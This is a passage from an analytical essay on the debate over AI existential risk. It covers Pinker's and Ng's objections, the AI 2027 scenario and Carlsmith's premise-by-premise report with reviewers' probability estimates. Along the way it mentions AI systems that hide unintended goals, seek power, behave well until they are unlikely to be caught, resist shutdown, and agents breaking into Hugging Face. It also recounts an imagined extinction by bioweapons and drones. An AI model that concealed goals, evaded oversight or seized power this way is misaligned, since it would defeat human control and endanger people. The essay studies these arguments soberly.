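The standard reply follows from that difference, and several people put it to Pinker or his readers. A commenter on the 2022 exchange wrote that AI systems demonstrably have trouble picking up the goal their makers intend. A commenter on the site of the political writer Richard Hanania described current systems as black boxes. People may not know how to specify a goal without loopholes, or how to find out afterwards which goal the system has. Aaronson asked more simply how anyone could be confident that no organisation would ever release an AI with a single open-ended goal. In his final contribution to the June 2022 exchange, Pinker again dismissed the "standard scenario" of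 an AI told to "cure cancer" or "make people happy". He addressed the possibility that people choose the goal badly, but not the harder problem that training may fail to give the system the goal they intend.

Other early critics took up Pinker's claim that worrying about AI has downsides. Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, agreed that money and attention are limited, but replied that this argument assumes its conclusion, because whether AI deserves any of either depends on whether the risk is serious. The failure of many past predictions of disaster is no reason to dismiss every new one without examining it.

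### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Pinker made his strongest objection in his exchange with Aaronson, a quantum computing specialist who was about to spend a year working on AI safety at OpenAI. They began by arguing about whether bigger versions of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020, would stop making silly mistakes. Pinker thought the more ambitious question, whether scaling would lead to general intelligence, made little sense. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A clever basketball strategy is stupid if the player is trying to lose, or if the rules change. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that there will be no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets".

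Andrew Gauthier, another commenter, pointed out that Pinker had shown only that a *strategy* can be clever under one set of rules and foolish under another. The same basketball player can work out a strategy for both sets of rules, and "general intelligence" refers to that ability.

Aaronson offered an example instead of a definition. He described an AI that thinks whatever Albert Einstein would have thought, but a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If sped-up copies of other great scientists and artists were added, the machines would soon do most of the world's important thinking. He argued that such a machine is possible in principle if brains are computers of some kind, so whether anyone can build it is an engineering question.

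Pinker gave three answers. He said that Einstein was not a genius outside physics, as his call for a world government showed. He also argued that speed is of limited use, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. A machine that blindly tries every string of n binary digits has 2ⁿ strings to try, so making it a thousand times faster lets it handle theories only about ten digits longer in the same time (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Finally, he said that science needs experiments, which faster thinking does not shorten.

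The point about exponential search doesn't apply to Aaronson's example, as Aaronson said in the comments. His machine already has Einstein's gift for finding shortcuts before it is sped up, so it doesn't search blindly. The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a better version of Pinker's doubt. He argued that a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected both relativity and atoms would, if sped up a thousandfold, probably produce thousands of mediocre papers. Davis accepted that a fast Einstein would have produced the papers of 1905 within a day, but saw no way to know how much more would have followed.

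Pinker's point about experiments is serious, but it can be overstated. Mateus Araújo commented that the theory on which special relativity rests was in place by 1862, so a fast enough thinker could have arrived at relativity 43 years early without any new experiments. Waiting for experimental results would limit such a thinker much more in biology or medicine. Pinker's argument is therefore strongest against proponents who, like MIRI, expect a machine to far surpass humanity very quickly. It is weaker against Carlsmith, who puts less weight on speed.

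A month later, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022) discussed *g*, the general factor that psychologists extract from IQ tests. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others, and Pinker has long defended *g* as a real and useful measure. The writer Sarah Constantin asked why one couldn't extrapolate it beyond the human range. Pinker replied that *g* measures differences among humans and doesn't explain how minds work. He compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines often have better sound systems too, he argued, but extending the rating scale doesn't teach anyone how to build a "supervehicle". He also compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone could define and would recognise, but which he said we will almost certainly never encounter.

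Aaronson thought that Pinker had changed his position. In June Pinker had seemed to say that "superintelligence" meant nothing, and now he said it meant something physically unrealisable. Aaronson saw no reason to believe the new claim either. The width of the birth canal and a tight energy budget limited the size of the human brain, and evolution never selected it for algebraic number theory, so he did not expect it to be anywhere near the best that physics allows.

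Pinker engaged with the argument for AI risk here, and Aaronson treated him as doing so. Pinker identified the premise he rejects, that AI can far exceed human ability, and he answered the standard replies when Aaronson and Constantin gave them. But he was only partly fair to the opposing view, because he kept describing superintelligence as omniscient and omnipotent, and Aaronson's fast Einstein was neither. It is also less clear than Pinker assumed that his objection would matter. A machine that was hopeless at novels and politics could still be dangerous if it was good enough at, say, biology or breaking into computers, and Pinker's "better and better gadgets" might include such a machine.

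Some of Pinker's later remarks were less specific. In a comment reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that discussions of existential risk from AI were "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, psychology, real AI and the history of technology. He said they relied on long chains of dubious assumptions. A long chain of doubtful steps is a good reason for scepticism, but proponents can't do much to answer the complaint until someone says which step is doubtful. Hanania's *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, which introduces an email exchange with Pinker, suggested that arguments over *g* had primed people to see intelligence as a single scale running through animals, humans and machines. That might explain why people hold the view, but it doesn't show that the view is mistaken.

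### The letters of 2026

On September 20, 2026, Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who popularised the idea of the weak man, challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. He wrote that Pinker had done enough calling AI risk proponents paranoid and preposterous and should defend his position against someone who would push back. In another post that day, he accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that proponents fear AI only because they are male and that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy.

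Pinker declined six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) argued that formal debates reduce a complicated question to two sides, reward zingers and depend on who is in the audience. If money was at stake, he preferred to bet on a verifiable prediction. He apologised for any offence, praised Alexander warmly and said that he had never criticised him by name. But he stood by his view that most "doomer" scenarios, beginning with the paperclip maximiser, are preposterous, and insisted that attacking an idea is not the same as attacking a person.

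Pinker then restated his objections, starting with the one from 2022. He said proponents treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". He argued that a real intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can know only what observation and experiment have revealed.

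In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied on October 6 that his argument needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent". In that sense, he wrote, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will pass human beings. He accepted that progress must level off eventually, but saw no compelling reason to expect this just below the human level. In response to doubts that intelligence is a single thing outside humans, he cited studies that found something like *g* in rats, primates and birds. He wrote that AI models show a similar pattern, in that those that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in each skill.

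This is a good answer to the charge of believing in omniscience, and to part of what Pinker said about *g* in 2022, that it measures only differences among humans. It doesn't make *g* a mechanism, but it isn't clear that Alexander needs one. In the June exchange Pinker himself compared *g* to horsepower, which he called a meaningful variable even though it doesn't explain how cars move. A pedestrian has good reason to care about a car's horsepower without knowing how the engine works. But the animal studies don't remove the limit set by the need for experiments, which was the other half of Pinker's objection. Alexander does mention in his letter that an internal OpenAI model had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, which required no laboratory.

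Pinker published his long answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), on November 23. It opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which a superintelligent AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills almost everyone. Alexander had said that he would like to read Pinker's words back to him and ask "Really?" after each sentence. Pinker used "Really?" as his first heading and asked it of Alexander's scenario.

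Pinker was careless with the date. After citing Alexander's estimates of a one-in-five to one-in-three chance that AI will wipe out humanity, he says that Alexander has not given dates, but that the authors' most likely year was 2027, "about six weeks from now". A reader would take this as the predicted year of extinction. But in the passage Pinker had just quoted, the killing comes about three years later, so 2027 must be the date of something else, presumably the arrival of very capable AI. The error is small, but a proponent would not accept the summary.

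Pinker's essay moves beyond his older objections. Hollis Robbins (2026) reports several of the essay's arguments in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard of the exchange in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. Pinker calls Alexander's probabilities "moods with decimal points". He lists safeguards, including legal liability for harm. He also argues that AI depends on people for chips and electricity, and that this dependence is insurance against an apocalypse.

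The argument from dependence is the most interesting of these because it doesn't depend on the AI's motives. An AI that needs people to keep the power on has a reason not to kill them, whatever its goals are. Proponents can accept this, but they also need to show how an AI that seeks power would become able to do without people. If the objection were right, it would rule out most scenarios of sudden extinction, though an AI could still take control and keep people working.

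AI risk proponents reply that machines won't depend on people for long, and the passage at the start of Pinker's essay contains this reply. In *AI 2027*, the machine first covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and kills people only when it no longer needs them. According to Robbins, Alexander expects people to hand over power themselves. To rebut this, a critic would have to argue that people would refuse, or that machines will still need human workers for a very long time. A critic could argue either claim, and evidence about factories and robots is relevant to both.

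The remark about moods may well be a fair criticism of Alexander's numbers, which rest on judgement. But it doesn't weaken the argument for concern, because a premise such as instrumental convergence doesn't depend on anyone's probability estimate.

Four days after the essay appeared, Pinker was a guest on the podcast of Michael Shermer, who edits Skeptic magazine. The description of the episode, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), includes the question of whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. If "desire" means a drive like a despot's, the question repeats the 2015 objection, and proponents already agree with the answer. But if it means that power would be useful for almost any goal, this is the question proponents have long wanted Pinker to discuss.

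### Alexander's case against Pinker

Alexander's complaint about personal attacks has some basis. The Edge passages attribute the fear of AI to a projection of male psychology, and the 2019 letter on Why Evolution Is True questioned Torres's motives. But Pinker made the remark about psychology alongside an argument about goals, so Alexander goes further than those texts when he describes Pinker as saying that people fear AI "only" because they are male.

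Alexander quotes Pinker accurately on AI progress but paraphrases him badly. He says that at each new GPT model Pinker seemed to find it implausible that AI would get any more intelligent, and he cites statements from 2019, 2022 and 2023. In 2022 Pinker addressed whether every scaled-up model would avoid the blunders of the one before. He answered, "Perhaps, though I doubt it", but predicted better gadgets in the same essay. In 2023 he noted that chatbots couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially". Someone can expect AI to progress and still have these doubts about how fast it will improve and how far one method will go.

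Pinker's forecasts were still poor. GPT-3 had failed at sums such as adding one trophy to two, but GPT-4 did them easily, and later models did far harder things. Pinker admitted in 2022 that his intuitions about what neural networks could do had been wrong, but he kept expecting the next obstacle to stop them.

Alexander treats this record as a failure to listen. He writes that he has had "a surprising amount of trouble conveying this argument" to Pinker, and cites Pinker's mistaken expectations about AI progress as evidence. But being wrong about progress is different from not addressing an argument. Someone could have predicted every GPT model correctly and still believed, without engaging with instrumental convergence, that AI is harmless because it has no lust for domination.

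The forecasts count against one of Pinker's objections. He doubted that scaling would cure the blunders because he thought huge amounts of training text could at best make up for the lack of a model of the world. If intelligence were a loose collection of separate gadgets, it would also be surprising for one kind of system to improve at arithmetic, translation and forecasting together. Such systems did improve at all three together, which is evidence for Alexander's picture, although part of the reason might be that developers train their models on more of everything. None of this evidence bears on Pinker's claims about motives or about machines depending on people.

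In 2022 Pinker described the case for scaling correctly, gave a reason for doubting it and said what he expected to see. Later models gave him good grounds to change his mind about scaling, but he had already engaged with Alexander's argument.

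## Andrew Ng's inquiry and the reply that the arguments are vague

Unlike Pinker, who argued with proponents for years, Andrew Ng asked them to explain their concerns. Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who helped start Google Brain, Google's AI research project, spent part of 2023 talking to people who fear that AI could cause human extinction. Afterward he said their arguments were too vague to assess. This is a serious answer to the charge that critics haven't engaged, since nobody can engage with an argument until it makes a definite claim. Its strength depends on what "vague" means, and critics use the word for at least four different faults.

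### What Ng asked and what he reported

Ng had long doubted the danger. In 2015 he compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #5*. At the end of May 2023 the center published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, signed it.

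Ng replied the following week in The Batch, the newsletter of his teaching company DeepLearning.AI. In *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023), he wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, and listed four commentators who had disputed the idea. But he respected several of the signatories and felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind. He said he was speaking with a few people who might have a thoughtful view of how extinction could happen, asked readers to suggest others, and promised to report back.

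One of the people Ng spoke to was Hinton, who had recently left Google. AIM's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution* describes them discussing the need for AI researchers to agree on the main threats, as climate scientists had done, because otherwise outsiders can pick whichever opinion suits them. They also discussed whether chatbots understand what they are saying, which Hinton believes they do. The two men may have discussed how AI could cause extinction, but the published account doesn't mention it, so there is no way to check Ng's later complaint against what Hinton told him.

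Ng reported what he had heard that autumn in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a Halloween letter in The Batch. People had told him that a bad actor might use AI to make a bioweapon, or that AI might accidentally drive humans extinct, as humans have done to other species. He found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they amounted to "it could happen". He compared answering them to proving a negative, saying he could not prove that AI won't wipe out humanity any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens here to do so.

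In December he told a US Senate forum much the same. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, he wrote that he had spoken with "many of the leading voices" on catastrophic risk, but he didn't name any of them there or in the Halloween letter.

So the plainest version of the charge, that the critic never looked at the arguments, is false of Ng. But his report suggests that he never heard the core ones. A terrorist with a bioweapon is an example of people misusing AI, which is a separate worry. The comparison with extinct species is closer to the core arguments, and Aaronson used it against Pinker, but Ng's version doesn't explain why an AI would gain so much power or why its makers would fail to make it care about people. Either he left this out or nobody explained it to him, in which case proponents can hardly blame him.

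Ng also began to talk about motives, telling an Australian newspaper in October 2023 that some large technology companies were "creating fear" because they would rather not compete with free, open-source AI. Hinton replied on Twitter that Ng was calling the idea of extinction a big-tech conspiracy, and that he himself had left Google to speak freely about it, as SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reports. Neither man was now discussing how extinction might happen. Hinton's departure answers the suspicion about money well, at least in his own case, but "conspiracy" was too strong a word, since Ng had accepted that many of the worried were sincere.

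A year later, in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Ng listed the rewards for spreading fear, such as attention, investment and rules that burden competitors. He then wrote that anyone's motives are hard to guess and that arguments on substance should carry the most weight, though most of his letter was about motives.

His conclusion has not changed since. In November 2025, in The Batch (2025), he reassured a worried 18-year-old that people would have plenty of work to do for decades. In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science", according to Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026). A month later he told an Economist podcast that he sees no significant existential risk from AI. RT's *Pionero de la IA despeja todas las dudas sobre el 'apocalipsis digital'* (2026), an article from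 the Spanish service of the Russian state broadcaster, reports his response after a group of experimental OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He called it an engineering problem and argued that developers make AI safer with each problem they find, much as commercial aviation became safer.

Ng engages with the arguments better in his remark about aviation than in anything he said in 2023. He denies that it will stay hard to give AI reliable goals, and he gives a reason. Proponents usually reply that aviation improved because people could study each crash and then build better planes, while a sufficiently capable AI might leave nobody able to investigate. Both sides can understand this disagreement without calling each other vague.

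### Four complaints under one word

Some critics who call the arguments vague mean that the terms are undefined. This objection mainly affects the premise that AI can far exceed human ability, and it was partly behind Pinker's doubts about the word "superintelligence". In The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026), Ng tried to make a related term, "AGI", more precise by proposing a "Turing-AGI Test" for deciding whether anyone has achieved it. Instrumental convergence has a similar problem with "power", as Tarsney found when he tried to rank an agent's options by power. The orthogonality thesis is less open to this objection because Bostrom defined what he meant by intelligence.

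Others mean that nobody has described how the harm would come about. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, asked for this in The Conversation in June 2023, arguing that people who label AI an extinction risk need to clarify how extinction could happen. The statement Hinton signed gave no mechanism whatever, so the request was reasonable. The four core premises don't describe a path either. They give reasons to expect a powerful system with the wrong goals to seek more power, and the missing part comes afterwards, between a system that seeks power and a humanity that has lost it. (The premise about instilling goals is more concrete than the rest, because experiments with video games have shown training give an AI a goal its developers did not intend.)

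A critic may also complain that the warnings come without a probability or a date. This is untrue of many warnings made in 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, cites a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. But a number doesn't make the argument behind it clearer, and Hubinger's post included no calculation. The complaint also applies only to the conclusion and to forecasts of what AI will be able to do, not to claims like the orthogonality thesis, which can't be given a date.

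The remaining complaint is that no observation would count against the claim. The founders of the AI company Mechanize have made this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It is most serious for the premise that reliable goals are hard to instil, if proponents treat an AI's bad behaviour as confirmation and its good behaviour as concealment. The premise about ability is much easier to test, because a long stall in AI progress would count against it. Instrumental convergence is harder to test than the premise about ability but easier than the one about goals. Researchers can check whether systems with unrelated goals resist being shut down, as Palisade Research did with OpenAI's o3, although compliance by a weak system is weak evidence of how a strong one would behave.

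Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, combined several of these complaints into a demand for a mathematical model of how AI is supposed to end the world. He said on the podcast EconTalk in May 2023 that he had asked well-informed people for one and found that none existed. People who worry about climate change or COVID can point to models, he said, and others can then dispute the assumptions and test the models against data. He invited proponents of the AI risk arguments to offer models of their own.

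Anyone building a formal model would have to define their terms and state their assumptions. Tarsney has since built one for instrumental convergence, which helped both sides by showing where the thesis makes predictions and where it doesn't. Modelling the whole route to catastrophe is harder. Epidemiologists can fit a model to earlier outbreaks, but there have been no AI takeovers to fit one to. Someone could still write down the equations, but they would have to guess the most important numbers. Cowen's demand for a model is therefore fair for parts of the argument, but it is too strict for the whole, at least where he asks for a test against data.

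### One in ten million

Ng's own complaint was about the missing path and the missing probability. At the Senate forum he showed what he wanted instead. Ng recommended listing the steps that a catastrophe requires, estimating the probability of each, and multiplying. His example was an AI that takes over and causes human extinction within 100 years:

1. A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 1 in 1,000).
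2. Other leading AI systems fail to notice it and raise the alarm or stop it (less than 1 in 100).
3. The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone, perhaps by getting hold of nuclear weapons or manipulating people into using them (less than 1 in 100).

Together these give 1 in 10 million. He added that at that rate, AI would be expected to cause human extinction about once in a billion years. He called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, but believed the risk of this scenario was "vanishingly small".

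With this estimate, Ng took back much of what he had said about proving a negative. He still couldn't prove that AI will never kill everyone, but he could give reasons for thinking it very unlikely, and nobody had asked him for more. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, holds that a 1% chance of developing a technology within a decade that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent precautions. That argument works only if there is some reason to believe the 1% figure. Anyone can assign the same probability to Ng's alien scenario, and a commenter on the post saw little or no evidence that such technology was near.

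Ng's first step is the weakest. His example is an AI that is told to reduce carbon emissions and decides the best way is to get rid of people. Most proponents don't think the danger depends on a goal like that. If instrumental convergence is right, a system could harm people in pursuit of almost any goal, so the scenario Ng considered very unlikely is much narrower than the one they fear. He also reasoned that today's systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. The reply is the same as to Thorstad's test of GPT-4o, that knowing what people want is different from caring about it.

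The multiplication also has a problem, because each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. An AI that had gone rogue without its developers noticing would probably also be good at hiding from other AIs, and if other companies trained their systems in similar ways, those systems might share its fault. One chance in a hundred therefore looks low for the second step.

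Replacing Ng's figures with 10%, 50% and 10% gives 1 in 200, or 50,000 times his estimate. Those numbers are no better supported than his, but someone who prefers them can now say which step they disagree about and why, which was impossible while the argument was only "it could happen". Joseph Carlsmith had already published an argument with numbered premises and a probability for each. Ng claimed only that *most* arguments are vague, so Carlsmith's doesn't refute him, but it was very close to what Ng asked for, and he didn't mention it.

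### Predicting the winner without the moves

Proponents often answer the demand for a path with a comparison to chess that Yudkowsky favours. An amateur who plays against the best chess program will lose, though nobody can say in advance which moves will beat him. Anyone who could would play as well as the program. Proponents argue that one can likewise expect humanity to lose to a much more capable AI without knowing how.

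The chess prediction is sound, and it can be exact. Under the Elo system, which rates players by their results, a player who is D points stronger should score on average 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula doesn't use the moves of the game, so the comparison refutes the claim that a prediction without a detailed path is always empty.

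The chess comparison does not support the rest of the case. Chess ratings come from an enormous number of games, whereas nobody has ever watched a superintelligence compete with humanity. The comparison also assumes that an AI would be humanity's opponent, as two chess players are by the rules of the game, but the premises about goals and power have to establish that.

Chess players start with equal pieces, but in a conflict with AI, people would start with the power stations, the factories and the weapons. Even a brilliant player can't win with a lone king against a full set of pieces. Skill also matters more in some games than in others. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can't beat a careful ten-year-old, because the game is too simple for extra skill to matter. Pinker's point about experiments is partly a claim that the world limits what intelligence can achieve. Proponents can plausibly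 reply that war, business and politics look more like chess, but they need evidence about the world to support this.

Even if we could correctly predict who would win, we would not know how much harm the loser would suffer. In chess, the loser usually still has pieces on the board at checkmate. The chess comparison therefore supports predictions of a loss of human control better than predictions of extinction, which matters to critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who ask specifically how everyone would die.

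Another reply is that many paths lead to disaster, so the total risk can be high even if each path is unlikely. Fifty independent paths, each with a 1% chance, do give about a 40% chance that at least one leads to disaster. Ng's calculation covered a single path, so it doesn't estimate the whole risk. But the paths may not be independent. If all fifty require the AI to manage without human workers, and there is only a 1% chance that it ever could, the total risk can't exceed 1%. A critic who attacks a step that every path shares answers all of them at once. Pinker attacks such a step in extinction scenarios when he argues that machines depend on people for chips and electricity, so pointing to other paths doesn't answer him.

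Proponents also say that describing one path only invites attacks on that path. They say that if they mention a bioweapon, critics explain how laboratories could screen for it, then act as if they had dealt with the general danger. Some critics do argue this way. Still, finding ways to block particular paths is a large part of safety engineering, and Ng wanted the steps towards an AI-enabled bioweapon listed partly so that regulators could "choke off paths" to it. Proponents who won't describe any path make that work harder. A better answer is to describe one and say which parts could change without affecting the conclusion.

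### Too vague or too detailed

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is the best-known attempt to give critics the detail they had asked for. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote it with Scott Alexander and three others. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research and build their own successors. One of these has goals its makers didn't intend, and conceals them. Competition with China gives the company a reason to carry on. The story has two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which it doesn't.

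Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the scenario's passage about how the AI kills people, part of which Pinker also quoted. The AI releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly, then sets them off with a chemical spray. Drones hunt down the survivors, and robots scan the victims' brains for storage. The scenario is specific, with a path, dates and predictions that people can check. Wennerberg reports that by November 2026 its authors' organisation expected an AI able to match the capabilities of an AI company's researchers sometime in 2027.

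Many readers find such detail harder to believe, with good reason. If a story contains ten independent details and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%, so any long scenario is almost certainly false as a whole. Details also make a story more vivid, which can make it *seem* more probable. Ng warned the Senate about this, citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on how images of tsunamis lead people to overestimate the chance of one.

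A proponent can therefore lose either way, because critics can call a general argument "vague" and a detailed scenario improbable or "science fiction". The technology critic Paris Marx, whom Wennerberg cites, calls apocalyptic scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that promotes AI companies' products. Ng used "vague" in 2023 and "science fiction" in 2026, though he applied the second phrase to a wave of warnings that contained numbers and dates but little narrative.

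Marcus has made both complaints. TerraDaily reports that in 2023 he was not very worried about extinction because "the scenarios are not that concrete". In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, September 2026), he called Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt he had seen and praised it as entertaining science fiction, but found its account of how AI would wipe out humanity weak and unconvincing.

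This is fairer than it may look, because a critic can ask for a scenario and then find that the one on offer is bad. Marcus also identifies the gap he sees. He expects machines to become superintelligent eventually, but he wants to know how every human being would end up dead, even if the machines wanted to take over. He complains that proponents know nothing about how wars work. Someone who understood logistics and epidemics could try to answer him, and he could judge the result.

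No argument can satisfy a critic who rejects general arguments because they lack detail and detailed ones because they are too specific. The same problem can arise with probabilities, if the critic calls a warning empty without a number and dismisses any number as a guess. One way to check whether a critic can be satisfied is to ask beforehand what would be specific enough. Cowen and Ng both pass this test, since Cowen said he wanted a model and Ng asked for listed steps. Ball, however, writes in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the real counter-argument is about the framing and not the probabilities, because the AI industry has set the terms of the debate. He may be right about the industry's influence, but no scenario or estimate could answer that objection.

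### What a fair demand would be

Critics can fairly ask proponents to define their main terms well enough for people to recognise what they describe. They can also ask for at least one complete path on which no step is known to be impossible, and for the steps common to every path. Proponents who give a probability should show what it rests on and name something that could happen in the next few years that would lower it. It would be unfair to ask for the exact sequence of events, or to treat one wrong detail as a refutation of the whole argument.

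Some of this is already possible. Constantin points out that the European Union's AI Act lists loss of control among the risks from the most powerful models, and mentions models that make copies of themselves. Self-copying is a definite event that developers can test for, even if the law is mistaken about its danger. Ng himself proposed a warning sign for bioweapons. He argued that before terrorists can use AI to design dangerous organisms, drug companies should be able to use it to produce many new cures quickly and cheaply. People can watch for those cures, though Ng could be wrong that they would come first.

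Critics should give the same kind of detail. If developers make AI safer with each problem they find, incidents like the one at Hugging Face should become rarer or less serious as systems become more capable. Ng should say what pattern of incidents would change his mind. If proponents think that several years with few incidents might only mean that the systems have learned to hide, they should name other evidence that would reassure them.

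## Joseph Carlsmith's report and its reviewers

Joseph Carlsmith wrote a list of steps with a probability for each more than two years before Andrew Ng asked for one. Carlsmith was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and he made his report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, public in April 2021. The foundation then asked other people to review it premise by premise. Twelve let it publish their answers, so readers can see which step each critic rejects and how much of the disagreement comes from that step.

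### Six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They understand the world well enough to predict what they could do with power over people. He calls such a system misaligned if, in situations it will actually face, it would seek power in ways its designers did not intend.

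He gave each premise a probability of being true by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Building aligned ones will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
4. Some of the systems people deploy will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total (65%).
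5. This power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the future open to humanity (95%).

Each figure after the first is conditional on the earlier premises being true. Multiplying the figures gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith was inclined to add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, such as one that begins when someone accidentally deploys a dangerous system.

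Carlsmith had limited confidence in the number. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he tried the lowest and highest figures he found plausible for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He felt that visions of the future this specific usually turn out wrong. He also admitted that he mostly discussed the subject with friends and colleagues who already worried about it. In May 2022 he added a note raising his total to more than 10%, but gave no new figures for the separate premises.

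### The reviewers

Four of the twelve reviewers were philosophers: David Thorstad, Christian Tarsney, Ben Levinstein and David Wallace. Nate Soares came from MIRI. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland later co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Leopold Aschenbrenner later wrote *Situational Awareness*. The others were Ben Garfinkel and Neel Nanda, who both work on AI risk, an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team, and an anonymous academic computer scientist. An economist also sent a review but did not want it published in this form. Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask, and at least two of the reviewers, Garfinkel and Soares, had already given Carlsmith comments on earlier stages of the work.

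The questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked reviewers to summarise the key argument and object to it. The Long Now debates have a similar rule. Garfinkel summarised the argument in eight steps, giving the main justification for most of them, and Carlsmith replied that this was basically what he had meant. Garfinkel then put the risk at 0.4%.

Garfinkel found the discussion of instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the report. He also complained that "permanent disempowerment" was unclear, and asked whether it would cover the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which emulated human brains run the economy. Carlsmith wrote that it would depend on whether the emulations count as human and on how far people had chosen to hand over power. Garfinkel's complaint was useful because he attached it to one phrase and supplied a test case that Carlsmith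 could answer. The report's discussion of why people might knowingly use misaligned systems did change Garfinkel's mind.

The final estimates ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). Seven reviewers were below Carlsmith's original 5% and five were above it.

Reviewers could reach similar totals for opposite reasons. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both ended at about 2%. Wallace gave the first premise, that it would be possible to build the relevant systems by 2070, only a 10% chance, but thought that if the first three premises held, severe damage was 95% likely. The engineer gave 90% to the first premise and 10% to severe damage, expecting people to learn from early failures. Evidence of faster AI progress should therefore have raised Wallace's estimate a lot and the engineer's hardly at all, so someone who knew only their totals would not know which argument to offer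 each of them.

The table shows five sets of answers. The figures for Soares are quick guesses he made to compare his view with Carlsmith's six premises.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Aschenbrenner | Tarsney | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible by 2070 | 65% | 75% | 25% | 55% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 0.1% | 40% | 50% | 90% |
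| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 65% | 40% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 0.5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 0.00002% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 69% |

Tarsney's view was the closest to Carlsmith's. He was somewhat more hopeful about avoiding severe damage, and thought that in some cases where AI took power, people might have been wrong to withhold it.

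### Where three reviewers part from Carlsmith

Thorstad gives the first and last premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith does, but he gives the second a lower probability and the third and fifth much lower ones. If he adopted Carlsmith's figures for the third and fifth premises and kept the rest of his own, his overall estimate would rise 32,000-fold, to 0.7%.

He doubted that humanity would lose power permanently, and he wanted a better positive argument for instrumental convergence, since an agent that would benefit from power will not necessarily pursue it regardless of the consequences. Carlsmith does not assume that an AI would, though. In his report he considers how people could arrange a system's circumstances so that trying to seize power would not be worthwhile, and he expects some misaligned systems to behave well long after release because the risk of getting caught is still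 too high.

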